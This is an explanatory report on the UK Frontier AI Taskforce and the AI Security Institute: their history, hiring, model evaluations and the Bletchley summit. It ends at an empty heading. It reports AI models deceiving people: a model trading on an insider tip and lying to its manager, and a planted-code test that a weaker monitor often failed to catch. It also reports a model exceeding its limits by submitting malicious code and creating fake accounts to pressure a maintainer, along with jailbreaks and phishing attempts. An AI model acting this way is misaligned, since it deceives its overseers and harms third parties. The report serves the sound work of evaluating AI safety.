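# The UK Frontier AI Taskforce: its record and legacy

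## What was the Frontier AI Taskforce, and what was it asked to do?

The Frontier AI Taskforce was a small unit of the British government that existed, under two names, from April to November 2023. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and had an initial budget of £100 million. On 2 November 2023 it became the AI Safety Institute, a permanent body for testing advanced AI models. The Institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to *Our First Year* by Ilott, its director, and Leung, its technology chief.

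The Taskforce began as a plan to spread AI through the British economy and ended as a team that studied whether AI was dangerous. Any verdict on it depends heavily on which of these one considers its job.

### The chronology

In December 2022 the AI Council, a panel of outside experts who advised ministers, urged the government in a memo to build national capability in foundation models, as the Council recalled in *The UK foundation Models Opportunity* (2023). A foundation model is an AI system trained on a huge volume of data and usable for many different tasks; ChatGPT runs on one. Ministers first mentioned a taskforce in March 2023, in an update of their foreign and security policy. They launched it on 24 April with a press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*. It was then called the Foundation Model Taskforce and had no chair. Matt Clifford,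 who chaired the government's research agency ARIA, advised ministers while they looked for one.

By June the emphasis had shifted to safety. In his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) on 12 June, the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, described the Taskforce's £100 million as money for AI safety. He announced an international summit on the subject and said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised the British government early or priority access to their models. Six days later, the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* announced the appointment of Hogarth, a technology investor who had co-written an annual survey of the field since 2018.

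On 7 September the government renamed the unit the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ministers told Parliament twelve days later that the new name acknowledged the unit's role in evaluating risks from the most advanced systems (UK Parliament, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update*, 2023). On 26 October, Sunak announced in the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that Britain would establish an AI Safety Institute. The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. On its second day the Taskforce became the Institute, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

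Accounts disagree about how long the Taskforce lasted because they count from different start dates. From the launch to 2 November is six months and nine days, while counting from the March mention gives more than seven months, so "about seven months" is a fair round figure. In its second progress report, on 30 October, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said it had existed for 18 weeks, which puts its start in the last week of June, just after Hogarth's appointment. DSIT also dated the launch to June, in a written answer republished by Parallel Parliament, and did not mention April.

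The shorter count leaves out two months when the unit had a budget but no chair, so it makes the work look faster than it was. But it's the better measure of how long anyone was actually building a research team.

### What testing a model involves

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the category changes, and a frontier model of 2023 is now far behind the frontier. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), DSIT's paper on what the new body would do, concedes that the term is disputed. Under DSIT's plan, the Institute could also cover narrower systems with a high potential for harm.

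An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or of how well its safeguards hold. An evaluator might check whether a model can find and exploit a flaw in software, or whether it gives real help to someone trying to make a chemical weapon. DSIT said that the Institute would not pass or fail systems, certify them as safe, or take responsibility for companies' decisions to release them.

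Pre-deployment testing is evaluation of a model by an outside body before the company releases it. Results that arrive after the release can't change that decision, and if the company has published the model for anyone to download, it can't recall the model either.

How much a tester learns depends on the access the company gives. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run, inspect and alter the model. With query access, the tester can only send inputs and read outputs while the model stays on the company's computers. If the model refuses to help with a cyberattack, a tester with query access may be unable to tell whether it lacks the skill or a safeguard is holding it back. A tester with the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further, to weaken the safeguard and check whether the model has the skill. Some arrangements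 fall in between, such as letting testers query a version without the usual safeguards. The June 2023 promise of "early or priority access" did not specify which kind of access the companies meant.

### Money and reporting lines

Ministers modelled the unit on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Britain's COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 under the venture capitalist Kate Bingham. The UK government promised the new unit the same "agility and delegated authority". Like Bingham, its chair, Ian Hogarth, came from the investment world and reported directly to the Prime Minister. He also reported to the Technology Secretary. Hogarth was unpaid, kept his day job, and agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models.

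The comparison with the Vaccine Taskforce is limited, because that taskforce had a product to buy and could tell when it had succeeded, while Hogarth's unit had to hire people to develop tests that barely existed. Ben Brooks of Stability AI made a similar point at a House of Lords hearing on 12 September, calling the existing frameworks for measuring the reliability of models "very underdeveloped" (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

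Hogarth called the Taskforce a "start-up inside government", which describes its hurry but not its legal or financial position. It was functionally part of DSIT, and in a note at the end of its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) accepted that it "plays by the same rules as the rest of government". The department's Permanent Secretary, its most senior civil servant, was the Accounting Officer, who answers to Parliament for the department's spending. The Treasury applied the same controls to the Taskforce's spending as to the rest of the department's, and the usual conflict-of-interest rules covered its appointments. Its civil servants worked under a senior DSIT official who reported to the Permanent Secretary.

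Hogarth could take a problem straight to the Prime Minister, while the Taskforce's money and staff came through the department in the usual way. His direct line probably gave the unit attention and speed more than freedom to spend. The Taskforce had no statutory power, so a company could decline its request for a model. Sunak defended that arrangement on principle in October, arguing that the government should understand the technology before legislating on it.

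In April the UK government said that the Taskforce would invest its £100 million in foundation model infrastructure and in procurement for public services. By June Sunak was citing the same sum as proof that Britain was putting more money into AI safety than any other government, and he repeated the claim in October. Either ministers had changed what the money was for, or they were counting all of it as safety spending when part was meant for something else. The £100 million was also the amount committed, not the amount spent. When members of the Lords committee pressed Hogarth in September, he said that the money had so far gone mainly on recruiting researchers. He had ten, and Baroness Harding, a member of the committee, observed that £100 million would pay for quite a lot of them.

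Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning who had sat on the AI Council, told the same hearing that the sum covered five years. He compared it with the budget of UKRI, the main public funder of research, which was roughly £7 billion a year. By that comparison, the Taskforce was a small investment that received a great deal of publicity. The DSIT paper of November set out a different funding arrangement for the Institute, promising to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding every year for the rest of the decade, as long as it was still needed.

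### The original remit and where its parts went

The Taskforce's three jobs were to research AI safety, find new uses for AI in public services, and strengthen Britain's own capability in foundation models. Ministers were still listing all three in Parliament on 19 September.

In April, safety mostly meant reliability. The government wanted models that the public and businesses would trust enough to adopt, and its launch announcement contained nothing about testing other companies' models for dangerous abilities. By September, such testing had become the centre of the Taskforce's work. In both progress reports, Hogarth described the mission as building a research team that could evaluate risk at the frontier, and he did not include either of the other two jobs in it.

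Only the public services strand had a deadline. In April the government expected the first pilots within six months, by late October. Hogarth reported no such pilot in either progress report, the second of which came out six days after the deadline. Sunak praised public-sector AI in his October speech, citing software that prepares case papers for benefits tribunals, but he did not link it to the Taskforce.

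The capability strand was the vaguest. Ministers had promised "sovereign" capability and investment in infrastructure, which could mean building foundation models or something much more modest. The technology site TNW reported in *UK splashes £100M on designated AI taskforce* (2023) that the unit would develop such models. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, ruled out the ambitious reading on 28 September, when he said in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), that the Taskforce was "not competing with the labs in building frontier AI models". In the end, the strand mainly provided computing power. The Taskforce helped DSIT and the University of Bristol to set up Isambard-AI, a supercomputer for researchers.

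Baroness Harding asked Hogarth in September whether the Taskforce had settled for reducing risks at the expense of creating opportunities. "No, not at all", he replied; it was "a sequencing challenge". He argued that national security risks came first because missing them could do great harm, and because a new organisation that tries to do everything at once tends to get nothing done. That's a reasonable argument for a unit with ten researchers and a summit seven weeks away, but the Taskforce never reached the second stage. On 2 November DSIT gave the safety research and the evaluations to the Institute and kept the other two jobs in the department as "policy functions". *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), the Technology Secretary's letter to the Lords committee about the change that day, described the Institute's functions at length but did not say what would happen to the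 rest of the remit.

In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee concluded that government policy had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety and should shift back towards opportunities, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024).

Both missing strands of work eventually returned. In its annual report for 2025–26, DSIT (2026) listed a Sovereign AI Unit, set up in November 2025 with up to £500 million, and AI tools it had built that departments across government were using. The Government Digital Service's *The Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2025) covers pilots meant to speed up hospital discharges and planning decisions, which is close to what ministers had promised for October 2023. It is hard to credit the Taskforce with any of this, because DSIT and the Government Digital Service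 both tie the later work to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which Clifford wrote for a different government in 2025. Clifford had been vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board, which gives the two efforts a personal link, but the institutional link ended in November 2023.

### Yardsticks

The Taskforce did one of the three jobs in its April remit. Judging it on all three would be harsh, because ministers changed its mission while it was still hiring, but judging it only on the September mission would let the government set the standard after work had begun. It is fairer to judge the Taskforce on whether it could evaluate risk and to hold ministers responsible for the two strands they let drop. Hogarth told the Lords that his own test was whether the average British person felt safer and saw some tangible benefit in daily life. The first is hard to measure over a few months, and the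 second was largely the job of the strands that stayed in DSIT.

The Taskforce officially measured itself more narrowly, by the total years of frontier AI experience across its research team. Hogarth (2024) still called this the "core KPI" (key performance indicator) in *AI Safety Institute*, three months after the summit. The measure tracked a real bottleneck, since DSIT employed only one frontier AI researcher when he arrived. But it did not measure what the team produced. The total rose with every senior hire, even if the team had no model to test, and two people with ten years' experience each counted the same as twenty with one year each. Hogarth also did not define "frontier" experience in the first two progress reports, so outsiders could not check the figure.

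Some of this work might have happened without the Taskforce. Britain was already spending public money on AI research, including £30 million for a new centre on responsible AI, and Lawrence told the Lords that he felt "a little annoyed" to hear that government lacked expertise when he had been advising it for seven years. ARC Evals, a non-profit that became one of the Taskforce's partners, had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release. The United States was setting up its own AI Safety Institute by the time of the Bletchley summit.

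Without the Taskforce, Britain would probably still have had an AI programme, perhaps one closer to the April plan, and companies and non-profits would have gone on testing some models. But in November 2023 it would most likely have lacked a group of specialists inside government who could work with the intelligence agencies. That gap is the hardest for outsiders to fill, because tests for national security risks draw on secret knowledge. Another part of government could have done the security work, and Lawrence wondered aloud why it was not in the Ministry of Defence. The American timing suggests that Britain would have been months late rather than years, although the Americans may have acted when they did partly because of the summit.

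## Did it build lasting technical expertise inside government?

The strongest argument for the Taskforce is that it brought people who understood frontier AI into a government that had almost none. Hogarth called this building state capacity, meaning the government's ability to understand and test frontier AI with its own staff and tools. In its first report, the Taskforce quoted Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who had said in May 2023 that "there's no one in the government who could get it right". By the end of that year, his remark was out of date. It is harder to say how much expertise the Taskforce left behind, partly because of the way it counted expertise.

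### Years of experience

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, DSIT had one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience and had paused a PhD to join. The table shows the team's total years of experience and, where Hogarth's progress reports gave it, the number of researchers.

| Date | Total years of experience | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 | 1 |
| September 2023 (after 11 weeks) | over 50 | no figure given |
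| 30 October 2023 | 150 | no figure given |
| January–February 2024 | 168 | 23 |
| May 2024 | no figure given | over 30 |

In October 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce announced that it had tripled the capacity of its research team. The researchers' combined years of experience had tripled to 150, but Hogarth did not say how many people there were. The figures for early 2024 were 168 years and 23 researchers, which would average just over seven years each. At that average, the team would have had about 20 people in October. That would mean it grew very fast before the summit and only slightly in the three months after it, which fits Hogarth's account of using that period to "consolidate and strengthen the team". This estimate is rough because Hogarth never said whether the 168 years belonged to those 23 people.

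He also didn't say how he counted people who were part-time or on loan, and the early team had several. Yarin Gal, the research director, remained an associate professor at Oxford. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic, joined to help scope the research programme before the summit. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang were on secondment from the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit they had founded. A professor working two days a week for the government is useful, but isn't equivalent to a full-time researcher with the same experience.

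Until May 2024, outsiders had little evidence beyond the summit demonstrations of how well the team could test models. That month the Institute published its first technical results, from tests on publicly available models. The results were modest, showing that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into answering a question it should refuse, could get past the models' safeguards. Hogarth announced them in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), where he gave a headcount but no longer mentioned years of experience. He was right to drop that measure, because outsiders could now judge the team by its work.

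### Recruits and departures

Besides Gal and Krueger, the Taskforce announced two well-known recruits in October 2023. Jade Leung had led OpenAI's work on governing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks). Rumman Chowdhury, who had run a machine-learning ethics team at Twitter, joined to work on evaluating AI's effects on society while remaining chief executive of her non-profit, Humane Intelligence.

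By 5 February 2024 two of these four had left or changed roles. Krueger went back to academia and advocacy after six months, but this is weak evidence of trouble keeping experts, since the Taskforce had tied his role to the run-up to the summit. Chowdhury and the Institute agreed to "find other ways of collaborating", in part so that she could continue her other projects. Her departure is stronger evidence, because she had been in the post for about three months and was the senior recruit for social harms. Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, soon took over the societal work.

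The same day, Hogarth appointed Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as a research director. Hogarth recalled that in July 2023 a potential recruit had doubted the Taskforce would ever get "someone like Geoffrey Irving". Leung became Chief Technology Officer that spring and stayed for more than two years.

### Hiring against industry pay

Hogarth called recruitment the Taskforce's hardest challenge. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission", he wrote in October 2023. The mission was to build the first team inside a G7 government that could evaluate frontier models. He also relied on word of mouth, and thanked AI researchers for telling people they knew to join.

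Pay has stayed far below industry levels. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, and that many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some called a "tour of duty".

The other difficulty was hiring speed. Civil service jobs normally go through fair and open competition, while AI companies often take a week from application to first day. In 2024 the Institute took this problem to the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the two devised "Class Approvals", which let the Institute appoint a small number of specialists without open competition. The posts had to meet set conditions, candidates had to pass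 several technical and behavioural interviews, and the Commission monitored the results. The Commission later expanded the pilot and offered the method to other organisations, so the Institute also changed how government hires outside AI.

However, these appointments are temporary. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists the Institute's Head of Testing on a 24-month term. In its *Response* to questions about such hires, DSIT said that many were technical staff for the Institute, some on short-term appointments. Government would therefore lose much of this expertise within a few years if recruitment stopped.

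### Partners and computing

The Taskforce also used expertise from outside government. By the end of October 2023 it had 11 partners: ARC Evals, Advai, the Center for AI Safety, the Collective Intelligence Project, Faculty, Gryphon Scientific, RAND, Redwood Research, Trail of Bits, Apollo Research and OpenMined. Trail of Bits, a security firm, worked on cyber risks, and Apollo Research worked on the loss of human control over AI systems. By February 2024 the Institute had more than 20 partners.

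These partnerships let a small team cover many subjects before the summit. But contractors take their knowledge with them when they leave, so the partnerships are weak evidence of expertise inside government. Their value depended on whether the in-house team learned enough to build its own tests, which it later did.

The Isambard-AI supercomputer came too late for the Taskforce to use. Hogarth wrote in October 2023 that such investments "fundamentally change the kind of projects researchers can take on inside the Taskforce", but DSIT records that the machine launched in July 2025, about twenty months after the Taskforce had become the Institute. The Institute benefited because it has priority access to the national computing programme that includes Isambard-AI.

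### The Institute's growth

In September 2023 Hogarth said he planned to grow the team by "another order of magnitude". By mid-2026 the AI Security Institute had about 200 people, more than 100 of them technical staff, according to its June job advertisement, *Director AISI*.

The AI Security Institute says on its website that its funding is £66 million per financial year. The New York Times reported that it had £360 million of government backing, which must be a total over several years, and that the American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had about $10 million this year. The British institute's annual funding is roughly nine times the American center's.

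The Institute is still part of DSIT, as the Taskforce was. In 2024 Oliver Ilott and Jade Leung wrote that the government planned to give it a basis in law, but it still has no legal power to demand a model. Its leadership has changed several times. Ilott, the Taskforce's first director, is now the Director General for emerging technology and AI in DSIT. Adam Beaumont, formerly the top AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director from 2025. At the end of November 2026 the Institute's Directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. Hogarth was still chair in May 2026. Leung stepped back from her full-time roles at the end of September for personal reasons and became Vice-Chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

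### Tests and tools

The Institute evaluated 16 models in its first year, and *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports a total of more than 30. These totals include models that were already public, so they don't show how many were tested before deployment. The Institute uses automated benchmarks with hundreds of questions, and red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from a model. It also runs "uplift" studies, which resemble medical trials and measure whether novices or students get better at a potentially harmful task when given an AI model.

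Inspect, a software library for running evaluations, may be the best public evidence of the Institute's technical skill. The Institute released it in May 2024 for anyone to use and modify. By November 2024, other governments and some leading AI companies were using it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that users now include several other national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them American. Outsiders can judge its quality for themselves because anyone can read the code, and specialists who had alternatives chose to adopt it.

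The best-known test came in April 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. The AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States with access, and it published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* six days after the announcement.

The Institute ran two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at expert level, where no model had completed a task before April 2025. The second test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which the Institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of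 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial control systems. It got stuck on the ordinary IT parts, so the failure showed little about its skill with industrial equipment. The Institute also noted that its simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

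A month later the Institute tested a newer version, which completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Test results can therefore go out of date within weeks, even when the model's name stays the same. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* attributes some of the public confusion about the model to there being two versions, one much stronger than the other.

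The Mythos evaluation is good evidence of state capacity. The Institute could do it in a week because it already had a difficult test, scores from earlier models to compare, and people who could explain the limits of the result, which a government that began hiring in April 2026 would not have had.

### Similar bodies abroad

By November 2024 there were ten such bodies in an international network. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) lists Britain and the European Union among the ten founding members, though Cavanaugh and Camilleri write of ten countries besides Britain. CEPA adds that Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up their own institutes.

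Britain can't take credit for all of these, since many governments had their own reasons to worry about AI. Its influence is clearer in Australia. Leung met government leaders there in 2025, and the country opened an AI security centre the following year. Olivia Shen, a University of Sydney researcher who helped organise the visit, told The New York Times that the British institute had become a template for others.

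### What outsiders can't check

The Institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. Ilott and Leung explained that test results often contain sensitive material. That's a sound reason to withhold instructions for making a weapon, but the secrecy also leaves outsiders to judge the Institute largely by what it chooses to publish. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report gave aggregated results from two years of tests, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The report shows how fast models are improving, but not what the Institute told a particular company before a release.

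There is little public proof that testing has changed a decision to release a model. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that the Institute's work strengthens safeguards and helps companies "make risk-aware deployment decisions". Two accounts give some support to the claim about safeguards. CEPA reports that the Institute found more than a dozen flaws in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that all were fixed before OpenAI released the model in 2025. Beaumont describes dozens of vulnerabilities found in joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic. But neither account names a model that a company delayed or cancelled because of the Institute. Anthropic had already decided to hold back Mythos Preview when the Institute published its results.

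The Institute's own testing has also gone wrong. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) records no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, and that the Institute had deliberately switched on internet access, which was its standard practice then but no longer is.

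### How much goes back to 2023

Several of the Institute's strengths come from the Taskforce. Hogarth chose to employ researchers inside government rather than leave testing to companies and contractors. He put the director of GCHQ and the deputy national security adviser on the advisory board, which tied the unit to the intelligence agencies from the start. Leung, Ilott and Hogarth all arrived in 2023 and still held senior posts three years later. Early recruits probably made later ones easier to attract, as the story about Irving suggests. The Institute also says it has tracked AI's cyber skills since 2023, although techUK says the evaluations behind the Trends Report began in November that year, the month the Taskforce ended.

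Most of the output came after the Taskforce. Even if all 23 researchers employed in February 2024 had stayed, more than three-quarters of today's technical staff would have joined since. Inspect and Class Approvals both date from 2024, and the Mythos evaluation depended on tests and staff that the Taskforce never had. In an interview with CEPA, Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the Institute, attributed its success to "political will early on, freedom to operate, funding, and attracting top talent". The early political will dates from 2023, but the funding and hiring had to continue every year afterwards.

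An early start was not enough to produce a large technical team in the United States. It started its institute at almost the same time as Britain and is home to most of the leading AI companies, but it now gives the institute a small fraction of what Britain spends on its own.

British ministers kept funding the institute after Labour won power in July 2024, though they could have closed a body so closely associated with Sunak. Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, gave it a sharper focus on security. In *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the economic benefits of AI would not be possible unless government could mitigate the risks.

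On 30 November 2026 the current Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, read to a committee of MPs from de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which warned that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". He then set out four principles for controlling AI, which he said had come partly from the Institute. He also credited Sunak with founding the Institute and called it "a global asset" (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). This praise is more convincing than Sunak's own because it comes from a political opponent, and the episode shows that the Institute's advice reaches the top of government.

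The Taskforce deserves a good share of the credit for government having a technical team and for the calibre of the people who led it, but much less for what that team can now do. Many of the staff were on short terms, and the expertise lasted because two later governments kept hiring replacements as people left.

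## Did it shape the Bletchley summit, and was its view of risk too narrow?

The Bletchley summit was the first public test of the research team Hogarth had put together over the summer. Critics focused more on which dangers the government had chosen to study than on the quality of the research, and some held the Taskforce responsible for the whole event. The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, called it "the group driving the summit agenda", which overstates its role.

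### Who did what

Sunak decided to hold the summit. Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black, a civil servant on leave, ran it as his representatives, with their own team in DSIT. From early September they negotiated with other governments and the leading AI companies. A key question was whether to invite China, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy. China attended, and a week later Clifford told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the organisers had always meant to discuss the testing of models in a separate session for "like-minded" countries, without China (*Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023).

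The government also set the summit's scope. Its official introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), named two categories of risk as the focus: misuse by bad actors and loss of control over advanced systems. It left misinformation, bias and mass automation to existing international bodies and domestic policy.

The Taskforce prepared the demonstrations that opened the discussions, and worked with the summit team on talks with over 30 countries. Emran Mian, the DSIT official in charge of digital technology, told the MPs that the department had got to know Yoshua Bengio through the Taskforce's advisory board. Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, went on to chair the summit's scientific report.

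Hogarth later wrote that the demonstrations and the government's discussion paper had led to the companies' agreement to testing and the decision to turn the Taskforce into a permanent institute. Sunak had announced the Institute on 26 October, six days before the demonstrations, so the dates don't fit the second claim. Countries also agreed the summit's declaration on the day of the demonstrations, so negotiators must have settled most of the text without seeing them. Mian made the more modest and believable claim that the research helped to "drive the conversation" in the room.

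### The demonstrations

The Frontier AI Taskforce planned ten-minute presentations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. The AI Safety Institute (2024) described the work behind them in a paper on its approach to evaluations. Some of that work was the Taskforce's own research, some was joint, and some came entirely from partners.

On misuse, Trail of Bits divided a cyberattack into tasks and compared a language model's performance on each with that of experts. It concluded that models might help a novice with a limited number of tasks, but this was based on expert judgment, and the study had no comparison group working without a model. Models provided general information about as well as web search. They were sometimes better at coaching a user through a problem, but they were wrong so often that they might also make a novice less capable. With Faculty,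 a British AI company, the Taskforce found that basic prompts could break a model's safeguards immediately. Its own researchers also tested models on 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023.

The societal harm work included a new test of career advice. Researchers invented profiles of teenagers, then asked a model to act as each teenager's friend and recommend a career. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model suggested becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. With less affluent parents, the figure fell to 13%, and the model usually suggested becoming a historian. The team also repeated an earlier study of image generators and found that newer models still produced stereotypes.

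Partners supplied the material on loss of control. ARC Evals, since renamed METR, showed an AI agent following instructions to steal a student's login details. The agent researched the student and drafted a convincing email, but failed to finish setting up an email account and a fake university website. Apollo Research put a model in charge of a simulated share portfolio and gave it an illegal insider tip. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time and frequently lied about it to its manager. Redwood Research had a weaker model check a stronger model's code for deliberately planted flaws, and the weaker one missed them about half the time.

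The Institute gave no separate findings for the session on unpredictable progress. The microbiology scores come closest.

Mian admitted that much of this work had not been peer reviewed. The Institute said the work was meant to show policymakers the state of the field, not to serve as robust evaluation research. Judged by that purpose, the demonstrations were fairly restrained. The discussions that followed were restrained too, which suggests that if the Taskforce was trying to alarm ministers about existential risk, it had little success. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), which summarises the roundtables, the group on misuse concluded that the latest models made attacks "slightly easier" for unskilled people. The group on loss of control found current systems "relatively easily controlled" and saw no existential risk from them, though it could not rule one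 out from future models.

### The discussion paper, the Declaration and the scientific report

The government published its discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, on 25 October. Its eight outside reviewers included Bengio and Paul Christiano, who both had ties to the Taskforce, but also Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising AI hype. *Frontier AI* has sections on market power, labour market disruption and bias as well as on misuse and loss of control. It describes catastrophic loss of control as "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk", in a passage reproduced in the forum post *UK Government publishes "Frontier AI"*.

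Two other documents accompanied it. One drew on intelligence assessments, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. The other came from research that the Government Office for Science (2023) had begun in April, before Hogarth arrived, with help from over 50 experts. So the Taskforce was not responsible for the whole package.

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), and New Zealand joined a year later. The signatories called fairness, privacy and the mitigation of bias "critically important". They singled out frontier AI for its potential to cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. Clifford told the MPs that the Declaration created no formal obligations.

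The Bletchley summit was still influential. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) traces the safety focus of similar bodies in other countries to it. The agreement between governments was less durable. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) records that Britain and the United States both declined to sign the statement from the Paris summit in February 2025.

The scientific report has lasted longer. Clifford compared it, with some hesitation, to the work of the IPCC, the international panel that assesses climate science. DSIT commissioned Bengio to chair it, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), and participating countries sent experts to an advisory panel. The Institute provided the secretariat. One MP, Aaron Bell, worried that a document needing so many people's agreement would be out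 of date by the time it was published. The response has been to publish new editions, most recently the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Its reviewers included 18 companies and about 30 civil society organisations, among them the Ada Lovelace Institute and the African Centre for Technology Studies.

Outside opinion of the summit was fairly good. The Institute for Government, a think tank, thought Sunak's interview with Elon Musk was strange but accepted that the summit had achieved some aims. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* called the summit "a very good idea which was, overall, very well executed", though the school was not a detached observer, since Black was a fellow there.

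### Present harms and corporate power

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals complained in an open letter to Sunak that the event was "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of frontier systems (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*). The signatories, who included the Trades Union Congress (TUC), Amnesty International and Mozilla, wanted attention for harms that people already suffered: algorithms that fired workers, loan decisions based on postcode, biometric surveillance, and discredited predictive policing.

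In a Guardian article excerpted in the Open Markets Institute's *Rishi Sunak’s AI plan has no teeth*, Georg Riekeles and Max von Thun argued that the summit's biggest failure was that it didn't meaningfully address how to rein in dominant corporations. They thought talk of extreme risk suited those companies, which were promoting the idea that AI is safe only under their exclusive control. They wanted aggressive enforcement of competition law instead.

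The Lords committee that reported on large language models in February 2024 complained instead that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. But the near-term risks it identified were cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation. Those are largely security problems, and the Taskforce's misuse work already covered some of them. A unit that followed the Lords' advice would still have disappointed most people who signed the letter.

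Researchers have since tested whether talk of extreme risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, who read headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also concludes that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, because attention to immediate harms has held steady or grown.

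This evidence is about public attention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' agendas. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024), describe a "visibility gap" between speculative risks and real-world consequences. People can worry about two risks at once, but a small research team has to choose what to work on, and I don't see how a survey could show what it would otherwise have studied.

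Mian replied that other bodies were handling present harms. He said the Information Commissioner was enforcing data protection law, the competition regulator was examining foundation models, and the gap was in frontier safety. His answer holds only if those bodies do this work. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, pressed him on the government's standard for recording the algorithms that public bodies use. It was voluntary, and Clark said it had produced only six reports in over a year. He also pointed out that the US planned for its safety institute to advise regulators on algorithmic discrimination. Mian said it was too early to know whether the British one would do the same.

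The charge of narrowness is stronger against ministers than against the Taskforce, which took a wider set of risks to Bletchley than the official scope required. The critics were right about the outcome on corporate power. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, warned leaders and executives on the second day about "a handful of private actors" entrenching their dominance (Kak (2023), in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*), but the summit produced no measure on competition. The Taskforce was badly placed to push for one because it needed the same companies' goodwill to get access to their models.

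### Civil society

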